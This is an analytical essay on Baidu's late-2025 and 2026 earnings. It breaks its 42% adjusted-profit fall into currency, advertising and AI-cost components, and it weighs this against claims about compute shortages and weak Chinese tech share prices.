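Baidu's 42% fall in profit is weak evidence that Chinese AI was in trouble. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine, and its profit fell mainly because of exchange rates and lower revenue. AI costs reduced its profits more clearly later in 2026, but by then the shortage Lin described fit its AI cloud business better than the lack of growth Semafor reported.

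### Which profit fell 42%

Baidu (2026) published its results for the fourth quarter of 2025 on 26 February. Net profit under GAAP, the standard American accounting rules, fell 66% in a year, from 5.19 billion yuan to 1.78 billion. Adjusted (non-GAAP) net income fell 42%, from 6.71 billion yuan to 3.91 billion.

Companies publish adjusted profits to show how the ordinary business is doing. Baidu's adjusted profit leaves out shares it gives employees as pay, one-time severance pay and changes in the value of its long-term investments, among other things. Those three items reduced its GAAP profit by 2.3 billion yuan. Baidu also reports operating profit, which leaves out interest, currency changes, investments and tax. Operating profit fell 62%, or 41% after similar adjustments.

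The 42% fall appears only in the tables. Starting that quarter, Baidu's commentary compared results with the previous quarter instead of the previous year, and on that basis adjusted profit rose 4%.

### What made it fall

The tables contain enough detail to split the fall in adjusted profit into its parts.

| Change from late 2024 to late 2025 | Effect on adjusted profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
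| Lower revenue | −1.4 |
| Higher operating costs, after adjustments | −0.7 |
| Currency gain turned into a loss | −2.7 |
| Lower tax | +0.7 |
| Investments and other items | +1.3 |
| Total | −2.8 |

The largest item was a swing from currency gains to losses, which has nothing to do with AI. A company that holds a billion dollars loses 300 million yuan on paper if the dollar falls from 7.3 yuan to 7.0, though it still has the same dollars. Baidu had a currency gain of 1.68 billion yuan in late 2024 and a loss of 1.05 billion a year later, and it includes both in adjusted profit. Without them, and ignoring any tax on them, adjusted profit would have fallen by only about 1%.

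Lower tax and better investment results hid most of the damage to Baidu's operations, so the 41% fall in adjusted operating profit is a better measure of how the business was doing. That figure is close to 42% only by coincidence.

Advertising was the main weakness. In 2025, Baidu's AI revenue rose by 13 billion yuan to 40 billion, but revenue from the rest of its main business, which excludes the video service iQIYI, fell by about 15 billion. Some of that fall was advertising revenue that moved into the AI category. More than 7 billion yuan of the AI growth came from "AI-native marketing", which includes advertising through AI agents and digital presenters.

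Business Recorder's *Baidu posts quarterly revenue fall despite AI bright spots* (2026) connects the weak advertising with a slump in Chinese consumer spending. Caixin's *Baidu Profit Plunges 42% as AI Push Erodes Core Ad Business* (2026) instead attributes it to Baidu's move into AI, which was reducing advertising revenue faster than it created new growth. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026), a Chinese commentary on later results, explains that when Baidu puts an AI-written answer at the top of a search page, fewer people click on the paid links below, which reduces revenue because advertisers pay by the click.

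Both explanations are plausible. A loss of users was probably not the cause at that stage, since Baidu's app had 679 million monthly users in December 2025, the same as a year before.

### How much was due to AI investment

AI investment probably had little direct effect on the February figure. Research and development costs rose only 1%, and if most of the severance pay went to researchers, they would have fallen without it. Capital expenditure fell from 2.3 billion yuan to 2.0 billion. The main business's cost of revenue, which includes the cost of running its cloud, also fell slightly. AI costs may have risen within that total while other costs fell, but Baidu doesn't publish them separately.

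The items that reduced Baidu's adjusted profit add up to 4.8 billion yuan, and lower revenue and higher operating costs account for 2.1 billion of that. Even if AI had caused all of this operating decline, it would explain only about 43% of the reductions. The true share must be lower, because the economy was weak and Baidu was also setting aside more money for bills that customers might not pay.

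The limit includes advertising lost to AI answers, which nobody can measure well. If Baidu had kept its old search pages, it might have earned more from each user for a while but lost users sooner to chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao.

The 42% figure may leave out a much larger cost. In the third quarter of 2025, Baidu wrote down its long-lived assets by 16.2 billion yuan, judging them to be worth that much less than its accounts had shown. Adjusted profit excludes this write-down. Companies normally spread the cost of a server over the years they use it, so a write-down also raises later reported profits by leaving less cost to deduct. Baidu's deduction for this, called depreciation, fell from 2.2 billion yuan to 1.8 billion in the next quarter. If much of the written-down equipment was for AI, the February figure understated what AI had cost.

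### Whether it was the start of a trend

Adjusted profit also fell year on year in each of the next three quarters. Baidu published its first-quarter results in May and second-quarter results in August. Deep News' *Baidu's AI Segment Generates 12.5 Billion Yuan in Q2 Revenue* (2026) gives the year-on-year change for the second quarter, and 凤凰网 analysed the third. Gross margin here is the share of the main business's revenue left after the direct cost of providing its services.

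| Quarter | Adjusted profit (billion yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Advertising revenue (billion yuan) | AI cloud revenue (billion yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 3.9 | −42% | 15.1 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.3 | −33% | 12.6 | 8.8 | 44% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.6 | −46% | 13.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| Q3 2026 | 2.4 | −36% | 11.9 | 8.2 | 39% |

GAAP profit gives the opposite impression for the third quarter, when Baidu went from a loss of 11.2 billion yuan to a profit of 1.4 billion, because the loss a year earlier included the write-down. The profit still disappointed investors, who had expected 1.65 billion, according to Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026).

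The February figure was therefore part of a trend, but AI played a larger role in the later quarters. Showing one more advertisement costs Baidu almost nothing, while renting out more compute requires chips, buildings and electricity. As cloud revenue replaced advertising revenue, Baidu kept less of each yuan it earned. In the third quarter of 2026, the main business's revenue rose 1% from a year earlier, but its direct costs rose 16%, mainly because of the cloud and payments to sites and apps that send Baidu traffic.

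Baidu also spent about 24.5 billion yuan on capital expenditure, excluding iQIYI, in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025. Its bank loans roughly doubled to 51 billion yuan, though it still had 277 billion yuan in cash and investments.

中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) reports that the Baidu app had 604 million monthly users in September 2026, down from 708 million a year before. Baidu attributed its weak advertising to the economy, changing competition, and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income.

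### A different obstacle from Lin's

Semafor described Baidu as "struggling to generate growth from its hefty AI investments". Lin had described the opposite problem, with so many customers to serve that little compute was left for research. More chips would help a company in that position, but they would mostly add costs for one that cannot find enough paying customers.

The two stories are in tension, so together they do not simply make a stronger case that Chinese AI was struggling. If Chinese companies were generally short of compute, good chips should have been easy to rent out. A shortage of compute is therefore a less convincing explanation for their position if their AI equipment generally earned too little.

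Baidu's cloud business looks more like what Lin described. Its revenue from AI chip rental subscriptions rose 143% year on year in late 2025 and 283% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase Baidu attributed to "mounting demand". 中国商报 reported that in the third quarter more customers were paying in advance and moving to longer contracts. Customers have more reason to do that when they are worried about getting compute later.

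Semafor's description fits Baidu's AI applications better. Their quarterly revenue stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 billion yuan from early 2025 to the autumn of 2026, even though Baidu kept adding products and features. One company can have both problems at once, with customers competing to rent its chips while revenue from its own AI products stays flat.

Serving cloud customers may have held back Baidu's research as well. 凤凰网 cites a Reuters report that some investors thought Baidu was falling behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, partly because its Ernie models had gone without a major upgrade. A shortage of chips could explain this, but so could Baidu's 8% cut to research and development spending in 2025, which came mainly from spending less on staff.

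Baidu does not represent the whole country well. Gordon writes that its capital expenditure in 2025 was 12 billion yuan, while Alibaba's was 123 billion and contributed to a 66% fall in Alibaba's net income. Alibaba is therefore a better example of AI investment reducing profit, and its researchers were complaining that they had too little compute. A fall in profit alone does not show which of the two problems a company has.

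### What share prices can show

The line Semafor quoted about Chinese technology shares comes from a Bloomberg column by Shuli Ren, *If China AI Is So Great, Why Aren’t Its Tech Stocks?* (2026). Ren wrote that since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, Chinese companies had produced some of the world's most competitive models, manufacturers had quickly adopted AI, and AI listings had helped make Hong Kong the leading place to raise money by selling shares. Ren contrasted these successes with the weak performance of technology shares, an embarrassment for President Xi Jinping just before the annual session of China's legislature.

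Ren was right that the shares were weak. Caixin's *Are Hong Kong Tech Stocks Testing a Bottom* (2026) reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index, which follows large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, had fallen about 24% from its October high by 17 March. It lists causes including tension in the Middle East, inflation, delayed cuts in American interest rates and heavy spending by technology companies, but does not list poor models among them.

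Interest rates matter because a share's price depends on what investors expect to earn in the future and how much return they demand. In a simple version of the calculation:

price = next year's profit per share ÷ (required return − growth rate)

If investors expect a profit of 5 yuan per share, growing at 4% a year, and want a 9% return, the share is worth 100 yuan. If they start to want 10%, it is worth about 83 yuan. The price falls 17% even though nothing at the company, including its AI models, has changed.

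Gordon reported in April that shares in two other Chinese AI companies had soared, with Zhipu up more than 570% from its January listing price and MiniMax up more than 470%. MiniMax had briefly been worth more than Baidu. Judging Chinese AI by these two companies would have led to the opposite conclusion from judging it by Baidu. But their share prices weren't a steady measure either, since both sometimes moved by more than 10% in a day.

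Profits would have been just as misleading. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, or about 6.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue, while Baidu was profitable. Yet a Zhipu model led the open-weight models in cybersecurity the following October. An index of listed companies also left out several of China's most important AI developers, because ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot were privately owned in March 2026.

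Good models can even hurt profits if many companies have them. In *China's Tech Stocks Are Falling Despite Their Own Breakthroughs*, published in The Wire China, García-Herrero (2026) argues that fierce competition drives prices so low that Chinese developers make almost no visible profit from excellent models. On this view, customers get most of the benefit. This explanation answers Ren's question better than weak technology does, but it also means Chinese labs may have less money for their next models.

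The Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology companies, had a large one-day fall in the same month that Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on Epoch AI's index. It fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026 and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres.
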